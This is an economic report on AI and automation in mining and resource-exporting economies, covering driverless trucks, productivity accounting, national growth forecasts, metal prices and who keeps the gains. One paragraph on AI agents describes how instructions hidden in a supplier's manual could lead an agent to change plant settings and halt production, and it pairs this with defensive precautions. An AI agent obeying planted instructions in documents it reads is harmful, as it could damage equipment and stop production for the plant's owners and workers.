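| Country | Driverless trucks, May 2022 | Driverless trucks, July 2025 | Share of world's automated and remote-controlled equipment |
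|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 706 | 1,024 | 21% |
| Canada | 177 | 344 | 7% |
| Chile | 33 | 208 | 5% |
| South Africa | – | – | below 1.4% |
| Zambia | – | – | below 1.4% |

Brazil is fifth with a 1.4 percent share, so South Africa and Zambia must each have less. Many South African gold and platinum mines are too deep and narrow for large trucks. But the last column includes some underground equipment, so this probably explains only part of South Africa's low share.

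Australia has high wages, large mines, cheap capital and many engineers, so we can't tell from its success which of these matters most. Canada's oil sands mines have some of the same advantages. Chile's fleet grew sixfold in three years but is still a fifth the size of Australia's.

Zambia is a more useful comparison because it lacks only some of these conditions. It has some big mines, whose foreign owners have access to international capital and expertise. These mines still use little automation, which suggests that wages matter, although the country's power supply and smaller pool of technicians may also contribute.

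These figures don't cover process control, so a country with few driverless trucks could still have well-automated plants. Driverless equipment also makes up only a few percent of the world's mining machines, according to InvestMETS' *EACON debut signals mining autonomy shift*.

### Small-scale and artisanal mining

Artisanal miners work mainly with hand tools, and small-scale miners with a few simple machines. They have no fleet to automate and usually no sensors. According to Efficacy News, Zambia's government has granted 1,488 artisanal mining rights covering about 4,296 people, or about three per right. That total excludes unlicensed miners.

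AI could help mining cooperatives through shared services. Zambia issued more than 90 cooperative licences in 2025 and plans processing and marketing centres for gold and other minerals, according to Chambers' *Mining 2026* (2026). A centre that treats ore from many groups could afford instruments and a trained operator. If it raised gold recovery from 60 to 70 percent, the miners would get about 17 percent more gold from the same ore. Most of that gain would probably come from better equipment, and a little from AI.

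Where many people mine by hand, average output per worker across the mining sector can stay low even if industrial mines become much more efficient. Giving small-scale miners pumps, crushers and reliable buyers would then raise that average more than automating another truck fleet.

### Can AI agents make integration cheaper?

Connecting AI to an old plant takes a lot of work besides building the model. Engineers have to find out what each signal means, correct years of inconsistent data, and write code that links machines from different manufacturers. General-purpose AI agents can do much of this work, because they can read documents, write software and run tests with little supervision. For example, an agent could compare the program of a 30-year-old controller with scanned drawings and list its signals for an engineer to check against the wiring.

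The saving depends on how much of a project consists of such work:

new cost = old cost × (1 – share of work agents can do × saving on that work)

Suppose a project costs $10 million, of which $4 million goes to code, data cleaning and documentation. If AI agents halve the cost of that work, the total falls by 20 percent, to $8 million. Even if agents did the work for free, the mine would still pay $6 million for sensors, networks, testing and training. But if the benefit rises in proportion to output, a 20 percent saving would mean that the smallest mine where the project pays off could be 20 percent smaller than before.

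Freeport's experience suggests a saving of this kind is plausible. Its engineers had to adapt about 40 percent of the Bagdad code for each new site, and agents should make this work faster. They could help most in countries with few software engineers. But someone still has to recognise when the agent is wrong, and a mine without specialists may have nobody who can.

Small error rates add up in control code. If an agent makes 200 changes and each has a 99 percent chance of being correct, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one is wrong. An error in a mill's control program could damage the mill, while a mistake in a maintenance document may just waste an afternoon. Tests on a simulated plant can catch most errors if the simulation behaves like the real plant.

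Having agents run equipment is harder than having them write software. *From Pit to Algorithm* (Singh, 2026) describes a review of truck-dispatch systems based on reinforcement learning. The reviewers listed 29 desirable features, 17 of which were missing from every system. Each system also optimised for a single goal, although a mine has to balance production against fuel use, tyre wear and the right mix of ore. These are specialised systems, so the review gives little evidence of how well general-purpose agents write code.

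Agents also create new openings for attackers. Someone could hide instructions in a supplier's manual, and an agent that reads it might follow them. If the agent can change the plant's settings, the attack could stop production. At the example plant that produces 510 tonnes of copper a day, a ten-day stoppage would delay about $51 million in sales. If connecting an agent raised the yearly chance of such a stoppage by one percentage point, expected delayed sales would rise by about $510,000 a year. Agents can also help defenders find weaknesses, so the overall effect on security is uncertain.

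A mine can avoid much of this risk by giving agents copies of the data, requiring an engineer to approve every change, and keeping emergency shutdown systems separate. These precautions reduce the saving, but agents would still be useful for documentation and data cleaning. Many companies are not ready to go further. In the Deloitte survey, 71 percent planned to use agents within two years, but only 25 percent had mature rules for overseeing them. Deloitte ran the survey in August and September 2025, before the stronger agents of 2026 came out.

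### How strong is the evidence?

| Condition | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| High wages, for driverless trucks | The saving in drivers' pay is about ten times larger in Australia than in Zambia, but China has the most trucks | Moderate |
| Sensors and usable data | Less digitalised American plants lost more from AI; many industrial trials stall | Moderate |
| Communications | Trucks stop without a signal, but no comparison of mines shows the total cost | Moderate for trucks, weak for plants |
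| Scale | Driverless trucks are concentrated at large mines | Moderate |
| Steady process | American continuous-flow plants had smaller losses, but the estimate is imprecise | Weak |
| Skilled engineers | Companies name skills as a major barrier, but expertise did not protect badly prepared American plants | Moderate |
| Low cost of capital | Higher interest clearly raises the yearly cost; its effect on adoption is unmeasured | Weak |
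| Reliable power | Zambian copper output rose despite outages, partly because mines could import electricity | Weak for large mines |
| Safety rules and labour agreements | One supplier expanded much faster in China than in Australia, for several possible reasons | Weak |
| AI agents that cut integration costs | They can do much of the software work, but savings at mines are mostly unmeasured | Weak so far |

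## How much can these industries add to national output per worker?

A mining industry that produces 12 percent of a country's GDP has to become about 8 percent more productive to raise national output by 1 percent. Replacing miners with machines raises national output much less, because mines employ few people and the gain depends on what work those people do next.

### Two routes to a higher average

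National output per worker (y) is an average across industries, weighted by their numbers of workers. If y_i is value added per worker in industry i, and s_i is that industry's share of all workers, then:

y = sum of (s_i × y_i)

change in y = sum of (old s_i × change in y_i) + sum of (change in s_i × new y_i)

The first sum measures higher output per worker within industries. The second measures the effect of workers moving between industries, and it is positive when they move to industries with higher output per worker, as when Australian working hours shifted into mining in 2024–25.

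In a hypothetical country with 10 million workers and a GDP of $1 trillion, output per worker is $100,000. Mining produces 12 percent of GDP with 2 percent of the workers, so each of the 200,000 miners produces an average of $600,000. Each of the other workers produces about $90,000.

Suppose AI lets the mines produce the same output with 10 percent fewer workers. Output per remaining miner rises by 11 percent, which by itself would raise the national average by 1.33 percent. But 20,000 people have left the industry with the highest output per worker. If they all find jobs with average output elsewhere, their move lowers the national average by 1.15 percent. The net gain is only 0.18 percent, or the $1.8 billion that the former miners produce in their new jobs.

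Even a gain of 0.18 percent would depend on the new jobs coming with as much equipment as existing ones. Without extra equipment, the former miners would add roughly their wages to output. If labour receives 60 percent of income outside mining, the gain would then be 0.11 percent.

If the 20,000 stay out of work, GDP doesn't change. Output per employed worker still rises by 0.2 percent, because fewer people produce the same total. Measured productivity is therefore slightly higher than it would be if they all found new jobs.

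The mines could instead use AI to produce 5 percent more value added with the same labour and capital. That would add $6 billion, or 0.6 percent of GDP, without anyone changing jobs. To achieve the same gain by releasing workers, the mines would have to let go a third of their workforce, and all of them would have to find jobs with average output per worker.

The last column repeats the calculation for a hypothetical oil state with the same GDP and workforce, where the oil industry produces 40 percent of GDP with 1 percent of the workers.

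| Change in the industry | Mining country | Oil state |
|---|---|---|
| 10% fewer workers, who all find average jobs | GDP +0.18% | GDP +0.06% |
| 10% fewer workers, who all stay out of work | GDP unchanged; output per employed worker +0.2% | GDP unchanged; output per employed worker +0.1% |
| 5% more value added, same labour and capital | GDP +0.6% | GDP +2.0% |

At the actual shares of GDP given in the first section, 5 percent more value added in mining would raise GDP by about 0.7 percent in Chile, 0.5 percent in Australia and 0.06 percent in Colombia. These are one-time increases. If the invented country's mines take ten years to achieve their gain, annual growth would be 0.06 percentage points higher for that decade and then return to its old rate.

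### Hulten's theorem

Economists usually scale an industry's gain up to the whole economy with a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978:

growth of national multifactor productivity = sum of (D_i × growth of A_i)

D_i = sales of industry i ÷ GDP

D_i is the industry's Domar weight. A_i is the industry's output relative to all its inputs, including labour, capital, and supplies such as diesel and explosives. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) illustrates the theorem with a technology that accounts for spending equal to a fifth of GDP. If that technology becomes 10 percent less productive, national output eventually falls by about 2 percent. The theorem describes the result after the whole economy has adjusted, so the loss could be larger in the first few months.

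If the invented country's mines have the same cost structure as the copper mine in earlier sections, they sell $200 billion of metal and buy $80 billion of supplies. Their Domar weight is 0.2. A 3 percent rise in output from the same labour, capital and supplies raises GDP by 0.6 percent. This is the same improvement as the earlier 5 percent gain in value added, because 3 percent of $200 billion and 5 percent of $120 billion are both $6 billion. Multiplying the 5 percent gain by the Domar weight is a common mistake, which gives 1 percent and overstates the result by two-thirds.

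Domar weights add up to more than one because industries sell to each other. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) describes this as a multiplier. When a power station becomes more efficient, it also lowers costs for the smelter that buys its electricity and the factory that buys the smelter's metal.

### When the theorem fails

Hulten's theorem is reliable for small changes in an economy where companies adjust freely and prices match costs. Large changes alter the shares of GDP that the theorem uses as weights. Suppose electricity sales equal 3 percent of GDP and the industry's productivity doubles. The theorem predicts a 3 percent rise in GDP. But if the country needs no more electricity than before, it saves only half of what it spent producing electricity, or 1.5 percent of GDP. *Nonlinear Domar aggregation over transforming production networks* (2024) describes research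 by Baqaee and Farhi, among others, on economies where the weights change. In these economies, the effects of several productivity changes no longer add up.

Bottlenecks cause errors in the other direction. Suppose a railway brings 110,000 tonnes of ore to a port one day and 90,000 the next, and the port can load 100,000 a day. Without a stockpile, the port loads an average of 95,000 tonnes a day. AI that steadies the railway at 100,000 a day raises exports by 5 percent even though the railway carries no more ore on average, so the theorem would not count the gain. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (2026) derives the more general result that where inputs can't easily replace each other, fluctuations that average zero still lower expected national productivity.

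*Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) shows that an industry can also matter more than its sales suggest when other companies must decide with incomplete information. By the theorem, losing 10 percent of an electricity supply worth 3 percent of GDP should cost the mining country 0.3 percent of GDP. But if sudden outages stop the mines for a tenth of the year, the mines alone lose output worth 1.2 percent of GDP. Preventing outages may therefore be worth several times what electricity's Domar weight implies.

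Market power makes the theorem overstate cost savings. Suppose a company with little competition charges $100 for goods that cost $80 to make. If AI cuts the company's costs by 5 percent and the company keeps its price and output the same, the country saves $4 of inputs, not the $5 the theorem implies.

Production quotas have a similar but much larger effect in oil states. If a barrel sells for $69 and the labour, equipment and supplies needed to produce it cost $15, an efficiency gain under a quota can only reduce the $15. The oil state's gain then falls from 2.0 percent to about 0.4 percent, and even that depends on using the freed workers and equipment elsewhere.

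### What documented gains would add

The 5 percent gain is an assumption, and most documented gains are smaller. The next table applies some of the documented gains to the mining country, as if every mine achieved them. Its other assumptions are that the mines spend $100 billion a year on supplies and wages, and that manufacturing makes up 9 percent of GDP, as in Chile.

| Documented result | Effect on the industry | Effect on GDP |
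|---|---|---|
| One percentage point higher recovery (worked example) | Value added +2% | +0.24% |
| Loading and hauling 15% cheaper (Rio Tinto) | Operating costs –4.5% to –7.5% | +0.45% to +0.75% |
| AI gains worth 0.6% of sales (Aramco) | Value added +1% | +0.12% |
| One standard deviation more AI in factories (McElheran and colleagues) | Productivity –1.3% at first | about –0.1% at first |

Gains on Aramco's scale would add about 0.26 percent to the oil state's GDP, because its oil sales are more than twice the mining country's metal sales.

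The haulage gain is the largest in the table and the least certain, because Rio Tinto's figure may not include the cost of the equipment. Part of the saving comes from drivers' pay, and that part raises GDP only if the drivers find other work. Countries such as Australia, where most large mines use driverless trucks, have already had much of this gain.

Together, better recovery and driverless haulage would add 0.7 to 1.0 percent to the mining country's GDP. If depletion lowers its mining productivity by 2.5 percent a year, as it did in Australia over the long run, the country loses 0.3 percent of GDP each year. The two technologies would offset two to three and a half years of that loss.

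### Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, took a different approach in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He applied Hulten's theorem to tasks instead of industries:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

With Acemoglu's inputs, the productivity gain is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, or about 0.7 percent over ten years. The 27 percent saving comes from early experiments with call centre staff and writing tasks. Acemoglu reduces the result to about 0.55 percent because many other tasks are harder for AI to learn. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that he still held to that figure in June 2026 and expected GDP to rise by 1 to 1.5 percent. GDP rises by more than productivity because companies also invest in new equipment.

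Other forecasts are far higher. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula with different inputs and got a very different result. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate, about 0.06 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, with an estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high number, but it based its estimate on data about how people use its Claude models, which Acemoglu lacked.

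*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates the formula with an experiment in which more than 500 professionals did consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Those with AI earned 81 percent more per minute than those without. Each year of model progress also cut the time per task by about 8 percent. Projecting that trend five years ahead gives an average productivity boost of 175 percent for the coming decade. The paper also drops Acemoglu's limit on which tasks are worth automating, because running AI costs little compared with professional wages. This gives 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or about 20 percent.

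That result is too high, for the same reason Hulten's theorem fails for large changes. The labour cost of exposed tasks is 0.199 × 0.57, or 11.3 percent, of total costs. If AI did all these tasks for free, and the country needed no more of them than before, output could rise by at most 13 percent. A worker who becomes 175 percent more productive needs 64 percent less time for each task, which cuts total costs by 7.2 percent and allows about 8 percent more output. If companies did many more of the cheaper tasks, the gain might reach 12 percent.

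Whether to keep Acemoglu's limit then matters most, because the limit would reduce the 8 percent to less than 2 percent. He took the 23 percent from research on computer vision, where a company often had to pay for a custom system. General-purpose models cost much less to deploy, so the limit now looks too strict and 0.55 percent is probably too low. The professionals in the experiment also used models without tools, so we can infer little about today's AI agents from their results.

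Physical work limits how far such gains can go. In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), "weak links" restrain explosive growth. Their model, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes it, lets AI automate tasks in both production and research. But tasks can't easily replace each other, so growth depends on human labour, which improves slowly. The same review cites Davidson and colleagues, who find that growth could accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

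National statistics don't yet settle the dispute. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had little effect on American productivity growth so far. They attribute the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They finished most of the analysis in June 2026, and larger gains could still follow if productivity traces a J-curve, lagging at first while firms adapt to the technology. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that published forecasts still differ by orders of magnitude.

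### The formula in a resource exporter

Acemoglu's formula counts only savings in labour costs, and labour has a small share of income in mining. In Australia that share is about a sixth. Even if as many mining tasks are suitable for AI as in the rest of the economy, the formula gives a gain of 0.2 percent for mining, compared with 0.7 percent for the economy as a whole. For the mining country, this works out as:

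0.88 × 0.70% + 0.12 × 0.21% = 0.64%

Mining contributes less than 0.03 percentage points of that total. In the oil state, where 40 percent of GDP comes from an industry with very few workers, the whole gain would be just over 0.4 percent.

The formula leaves out the most valuable uses of AI in mines. Raising copper recovery by one percentage point adds 0.24 percent to the mining country's GDP without saving any labour, which is about ten times the gain the formula attributes to mining. An estimate for a resource exporter should therefore add the gains from ore and equipment separately, without counting drivers' wages twice.

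Mining's share of the total gain depends on how much AI raises productivity in other industries. On Acemoglu's figures, the 0.7 to 1.0 percent gain from driverless haulage and better recovery would be at least as large as the gain from AI in all other industries. But if AI raises productivity outside mining by 8 to 12 percent, those industries would add 7 to 11 percent to GDP, and mining would supply only about a tenth of the total gain.

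Even so, a few industries can dominate growth for a while. Wyonch cites research by Arnold Harberger which found that, over any five-year period, industries making up less than half of the American economy accounted for all of its productivity growth. The industries were rarely the same from one period to the next, so a government can't easily pick them in advance.

### Canada's nearly $200 billion

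The Government of Canada expects its AI strategy to support a 3 percent increase in GDP, "representing nearly $200 billion in GDP gains", through higher labour productivity. All amounts are in Canadian dollars. Canada's GDP is roughly $3.2 trillion a year, so 3 percent is only about $96 billion. The strategy gives no method or end year beside the figure. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) called the gain a target of $200 billion in additional economic growth.

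The $200 billion gain in GDP is a running total up to 2031, according to Hemmadi and Osman (2026) in *Canada’s new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth*. For example, the gains would add up to $200 billion if GDP were 0.5 percent higher than otherwise in 2028, 1 percent in 2029, 1.75 percent in 2030 and 3 percent in 2031.

The strategy also cites an estimate that generative AI alone could add $187 billion a year by 2030. That is nearly twice the annual gain the government's target implies for 2031, although the target itself is a slightly larger figure because it is cumulative.

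It is also unclear how much of the 3 percent target would be met without the strategy. The document cites forecasts that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3 to 1.1 percent a year "even before the Strategy's impacts". Over five years, that comes to between 1.5 and 5.6 percent, a range that includes the target.

The strategy also aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. If the share rises steadily, it would reach 42 percent in 2031, an increase of 30 percentage points. If the new users are typical in size, AI would have to raise their output by an average of 10 percent to add 3 percent to GDP. Statistics Canada found a similar productivity gap, 10.2 percent, between AI users and similar companies, but it halved after further adjustments. To meet the GDP target, AI would have to cause a gain of about 10 percent within five years. Larger companies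 adopt AI first, which would make the target somewhat easier to reach.

The government also expects up to 250,000 new jobs, about 1.2 percent of Canadian employment. At average productivity, these workers would raise GDP by about 1.2 percent without raising output per worker. Wealth Professional's *Carney launches Canada's AI for All strategy* mentions a contrary forecast in which AI first eliminates more than half a million jobs. If those people stayed out of work, output per employed worker could rise while GDP did not. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* reports that critics called the strategy "very short on details" and said it left out, among other things, its effect on jobs.

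Resource industries could supply only a small part of the 3 percent. If they made up 8 percent of GDP and produced 5 percent more value added from the same labour and capital, they would contribute 0.4 percentage points.

Other Canadian forecasts cover different periods and industries. A Deloitte study for Scale AI, a federally funded innovation group, puts the benefit of generative AI at up to $78 billion by 2030 across 13 sectors (Lowey, 2025, *Widespread adoption of AI could significantly boost Canada’s GDP and productivity*). The Conference Board of Canada's *Canada’s AI Economy* (2025) forecasts that labour productivity will rise by 17.1 percent over 20 years, or about 0.8 percent a year, assuming "full integration" of AI. It values the productivity gains at $180 billion, but that is less than 6 percent of current GDP, so the two figures can't measure the same increase in national output.

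### McKinsey's $450 billion to $750 billion

McKinsey estimates that higher productivity could be worth $450 billion to $750 billion a year to mining and metals companies worldwide, or roughly 15 to 25 percent of the industry's 2025 revenue of $3.1 trillion. In the mining country, where metal sales equal 20 percent of GDP, gains on that scale would add 3 to 5 percent to GDP, four to five times as much as driverless haulage and better recovery combined.

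One reason for the difference is that McKinsey estimates the "full potential" of more than 150 known innovations, assuming the whole industry adopts those that suit it. Many of these are not AI, such as robotics, cheaper construction of new mines and buying supplies from the lowest-cost countries. Cheaper supplies raise a mine's profit but not always national income. If a Chilean contractor cuts its price by 10 percent and does the same work, the mine gains what the contractor loses.

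Much of the money would also go to countries that are not resource exporters. China accounts for about 40 percent of the industry's revenue and would receive $180 billion to $300 billion a year if the gains were proportional to revenue. Steel, including the iron ore and coal used to make it, and thermal coal account for 49 percent of the industry's revenue. McKinsey warns that not all of the value would become profit, because widespread adoption could lower metal prices.

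A government can turn the estimate into a rough forecast by making the missing assumptions explicit:

gain in GDP = McKinsey's share of revenue × share due to AI × share achieved × Domar weight

If AI accounts for a third of the potential 3 to 5 percent gain in the mining country's GDP, and mines achieve half of that third within ten years, GDP rises by 0.5 to 0.8 percent, or 0.05 to 0.08 percentage points a year. Both fractions are guesses, but the result is close to the one from documented gains. Using the full 3 to 5 percent would mean assuming that mines get much more out of new technology than they have so far.

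## Who keeps the gain from more efficient production?

If every copper exporter used AI to produce 5 percent more, the price could fall so far that they would all earn less. The gain would then go to the countries that buy the copper. Even when the price doesn't fall, part of the gain goes to foreign shareholders and foreign suppliers of equipment and software.

### What happens to the price

The price elasticity of demand measures how much more of a product people buy when it gets cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 percent price cut raises demand by 0.5 percent. The effect of extra supply on the price is therefore roughly:

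change in price = –(change in quantity sold) ÷ elasticity of demand

To sell 5 percent more metal, producers as a group have to accept a price about 10 percent lower. Their revenue therefore falls by about 5.5 percent (1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945).

A small exporter has almost no effect on the price. If it supplies 1 percent of the market, producing 5 percent more adds 0.05 percent to world supply and lowers the price by 0.1 percent, so it earns 4.9 percent more. An exporter with a quarter of the market, roughly Chile's position in copper, would lower the price by 2.5 percent and earn 2.4 percent more. Panagariya, Shah and Mishra, in *Demand Elasticities in International Trade*, found that small exporters also have little effect on price in textiles. Bangladesh was a small supplier with many competitors, and the elasticity of American demand for its products was above 65, which means it could sell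 much more with only a slight fall in price.

This table shows how a small exporter's revenue changes, depending on what the others do:

| | Other exporters don't use AI | All other exporters use AI |
|---|---|---|
| It uses AI | +5% | –5.5% |
| It doesn't use AI | 0% | –10% |

A small exporter does better with AI whether or not other exporters use it, even though all exporters would earn more if none of them used it to raise output.

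The size of the price fall depends on the metal. *Industrialization and the Demand for Mineral Commodities* (Stuermer, 2014) uses data from 12 industrialised countries going back to 1840 to estimate long-run price elasticities of demand of about 0.4 for copper, 0.7 to 0.8 for aluminium, and 0.2 or less for lead, tin and zinc. All are below 1, which implies that extra output lowers total revenue from each metal.

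Other estimates are less clear. *What Drives Mineral Commodity Prices* (Capliez, Grekou and colleagues, 2026) collects 525 published demand elasticities for minerals, which average 0.15. That average counts every statistically insignificant estimate as zero, and the rest average about 0.39, close to Stuermer's figure for copper. But 30 estimates of how prices respond to production show a much smaller price fall than these elasticities imply, 0.63 percent for each 1 percent of extra output. At that rate, 5 percent more output would still raise revenue by 1.7 percent. These estimates may understate the price fall, because mines also produce more when demand is strong and prices are high.

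Some mines would cut production as the price fell, which would limit the losses. In the studies that Capliez and colleagues collected, a 1 percent fall in price reduces supply by 0.33 percent on average. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, the price would then fall by 5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.33), or about 6 percent. Output would rise by 3 percent instead of 5, and revenue would fall by about 3 percent. The mines that cut back would also save on fuel and labour. But this adjustment is slow, and Capliez and colleagues find that supply has become less responsive to prices over time.

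Growing demand could hide AI's entire effect on the copper price. Stuermer finds that copper demand rises in proportion to manufacturing output, so 5 percent more manufacturing would absorb 5 percent more copper at the same price. The price might then keep rising but stay lower than it would have been without AI. Capliez and colleagues find that changes in supply explained only about 15 percent of the variation in copper prices from 1998 to 2020, so an exporter would have trouble finding AI's effect in price data.

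### Immiserizing growth

Lower revenue doesn't always make a country poorer, because it can move workers out of mining and replace some imports with its own products. Bhagwati (1958), in *Immiserizing Growth*, worked out when these adjustments are too weak to prevent a loss. His model has two countries, two goods and full employment, and only one of the countries grows. Growth makes that country poorer if:

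(C ÷ M) × ε + (Y ÷ M) × σ + γ < 1 – η

M is the country's imports, Y is its own production of the same kind of goods, and C is its total consumption of them. ε measures how strongly consumers switch to other goods when imports become more expensive, and σ measures how strongly local producers expand in response. γ is the share of the growth that would go into making import-type goods if prices didn't change. η is the elasticity of foreign demand for the country's exports.

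Suppose a group of metal exporters acts like a single country and faces a demand elasticity of 0.5, so the right side of the formula is 0.5. All the growth is in mining (γ = 0), and ε and σ are both 0.2.

| Production of import-type goods | Left side of the formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of imports | 1.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.3 | Growth makes the group poorer |
| Twice imports | 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.0 | Growth makes the group richer |

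Countries that make few of the goods they need, including many resource exporters, are therefore the most exposed. Todorova, in *World Demand as a Determinant of Immiserizing Growth*, concludes that only a few products, mainly food and natural resources such as oil, face world demand inelastic enough for such growth to occur.

An exporter that expands alone is much less likely to become poorer as a result. If world demand has an elasticity of 0.5 and other producers don't respond, the elasticity facing one exporter is 0.5 divided by its market share, which falls below 1 only if the exporter has more than half of the market. Growth could still make a smaller exporter poorer if γ were negative, meaning that mining drew workers and capital from industries that compete with imports. Bhagwati cites a proof that better technology in only one industry can have this effect. Spending the revenue from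 a mining boom can also shrink those industries.

Governments can also restrict supply. In *Optimal Policies and Immiserizing Growth* (1969), Bhagwati pointed out that a country with power over world prices could avoid the loss by setting the right tariff. A tax or quota on exports works similarly, and oil exporters already use production quotas. But a small exporter that taxes its metal mostly loses sales to other exporters, so restricting supply requires an agreement among many countries.

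Growth can also hurt a country too small to influence world prices if it already has a tariff. Dinopoulos (2005), in *Immiserizing Growth in Expanding Economies*, traces this result to the economist Harry Johnson. The result is more relevant to smelters that survive only because of a tariff than to export mines. If AI encourages such a smelter to expand, the smelter may draw workers and capital away from more valuable uses.

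### Production and purchasing power

Productivity statistics hold prices constant, so they can show a gain while a country's income falls. The mining country in the earlier examples has a GDP of $1 trillion. Its mines sell $200 billion of metal and buy $80 billion of supplies. Suppose they export all the metal, AI raises output by 5 percent with the same inputs, and the price falls by 10 percent because other exporters use AI too.

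| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining value added, constant prices | $120 billion | $130 billion | +8.3% |
| Real GDP | $1,000 billion | $1,010 billion | +1.0% |
| Metal sales, actual prices | $200 billion | $189 billion | –5.5% |
| Real gross domestic income | $1,000 billion | $989 billion | –1.1% |

Labour productivity in the mines rises by 8.3 percent, but the country can buy less than before.

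Real gross domestic income measures what a country's production can buy:

real gross domestic income = real GDP + trading gain

The trading gain is negative when a country's export prices fall relative to its import prices. Statisticians calculate it by dividing the value of exports by an index of import prices, then subtracting the volume of exports, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian National Accounts* for December 2004. In the example, import prices stay the same, the value of exports is $189 billion and their volume is $210 billion, so the trading gain is a loss of $21 billion. The United States uses the price of everything its residents buy, including domestic goods, instead of import prices alone, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *command basis gross domestic product*.

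Australia's mining boom had the opposite effect. From 2001–02 to 2011–12, real GDP grew by an average of 3.1 percent a year and real gross domestic income by 4.3 percent, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Recent trends in real income growth* (2013). Over ten years, that difference would leave income 12 percent higher than if it had grown only as fast as production. Mining's measured productivity fell during much of this period, so it was a poor guide to how well the country was doing.

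Australia's real GDP rose by 0.4 percent in the June quarter of 2026, but its terms of trade fell by 1.6 percent as war in the Middle East made imported fuel, fertiliser and plastics more expensive. Real net national disposable income, which adjusts for the terms of trade, wear on equipment and net payments abroad, did not grow, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian National Accounts* (2026). The terms of trade rose by 2.3 percent in the next quarter, according to the bureau's *Australian economy grew 0.3% in the September quarter* (2026). Swings of this size can outweigh a year's gain from industrial AI.

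Cutting costs is safer for exporters as a group than producing more. If AI let the mining country's mines use $10 billion less in supplies while selling the same amount of metal, real GDP and real gross domestic income would both rise by 1 percent. But companies may not hold output steady, because lower costs make poorer ore worth mining.

A price fall can hurt government budgets more than national income. If the mines pay $20 billion in wages, the fall in metal sales cuts their profits from $100 billion to $89 billion. Revenue from a tax on profits falls by 11 percent, while royalties based on sales fall by 5.5 percent.

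### Where an extra dollar goes

Now suppose the price stays the same, and AI helps a mine sell $100 million more metal a year. Foreigners own 80 percent of the mine. The government charges a royalty of 5 percent of sales and taxes profits at 30 percent. The costs in the table are also assumptions.

| Use of the money | Amount | Stays in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign software licence | $10.0 million | – |
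| Wear on imported equipment | $15.0 million | – |
| Pay of local technicians | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Royalty | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Tax on the remaining $65 million | $19.5 million | $19.5 million |
| Local shareholders | $9.1 million | $9.1 million |
| Foreign shareholders | $36.4 million | – |
| Total | $100.0 million | $38.6 million |

The country keeps about 39 cents of each extra dollar of sales, but its GDP rises by 90 cents because GDP leaves out only the software licence. Gross national income (GNI), which also subtracts income paid to foreign owners and lenders and adds income that residents receive from abroad, rises by about 54 cents. Subtracting the wear on the equipment leaves the 39 cents.

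For a dollar of profit, the calculation is simpler:

share kept = 1 – foreign ownership × (1 – tax rate)

Australia taxes large companies at 30 percent, while Norway taxes profits from oil and gas production at 78 percent. If foreigners own 80 percent of a company, Australia keeps 44 cents of each dollar of profit and Norway keeps 82 cents. The Norwegian state owns 67 percent of Equinor, so Norway would keep 93 cents even if foreigners held all the other shares.

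High taxes on profit also make the government share the risk. Companies can generally deduct the cost of a failed AI project from their taxable profit, so the Norwegian state bears up to 78 percent of the loss. With taxes on sales, such as royalties, the government doesn't share these costs. A high royalty can stop a company from mining poor ore that AI would otherwise have made profitable.

In Australia's national figures, payments to foreign owners have had a smaller effect than this example might suggest. Changes in net income paid abroad reduced real income growth by 0.5 percentage points a year from 2003–04 to 2006–07, but added 0.3 points a year over the next five years. Mining is only part of the economy, and Australians also earn income from their investments abroad. Over the whole decade, the terms of trade had a much larger effect on real income growth.

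Investment adds less to a country's GDP when the equipment is imported. Australian business investment rose by 6.6 percent in the September quarter of 2026, driven by data centres and energy infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *Australia's GDP rises 0.3 pct in Q3* (2026). GDP rose by only 0.3 percent, partly because much of the equipment came from abroad. Likewise, if a mine spends $100 million on driverless trucks and $90 million of that goes on imports, the purchase adds only $10 million to GDP that year, and any further gain has to come from using the trucks.

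### Jobs near the mine

A country can gain from automation while the towns near its mines lose. In *Exploring the social dimensions of autonomous and remote operation mining*, McNab, Onate and colleagues (2013) studied this risk for three years at the University of Queensland, using interviews, workplace visits and scenarios. They expected automation to remove about half the jobs inside an open pit. They also expected more of the remaining mining jobs to move to capital cities, leaving regional towns with fewer people, less business and fewer public services.

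Estimates of how much automation reduces a mine's total workforce vary widely. *Autonomous and remote operation technologies in Australian mining* (McNab and Garcia-Vasquez, 2011) reports that industry representatives expected a reduction of 30 to 40 percent at heavily automated mines. It also cites an estimate of 75 percent for a BHP nickel mine that automated all its trucks. That seems too high, because a mine also needs many people to run the plant and maintain equipment. In the earlier example, replacing 200 drivers with 60 controllers and technicians cut the mine's workforce by 14 percent.

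The University of Queensland study predicted that the total number of Australian mining jobs would not fall, because the industry was growing. Later evidence broadly fits its predictions. Hours worked in Australian mining were still rising in 2024–25, partly because of bad weather, and Rio Tinto's controllers work in Perth, far from the mines. But neither fact shows what happened to incomes in mining towns. In the United States, employment and wages fell in the areas most exposed to robots.

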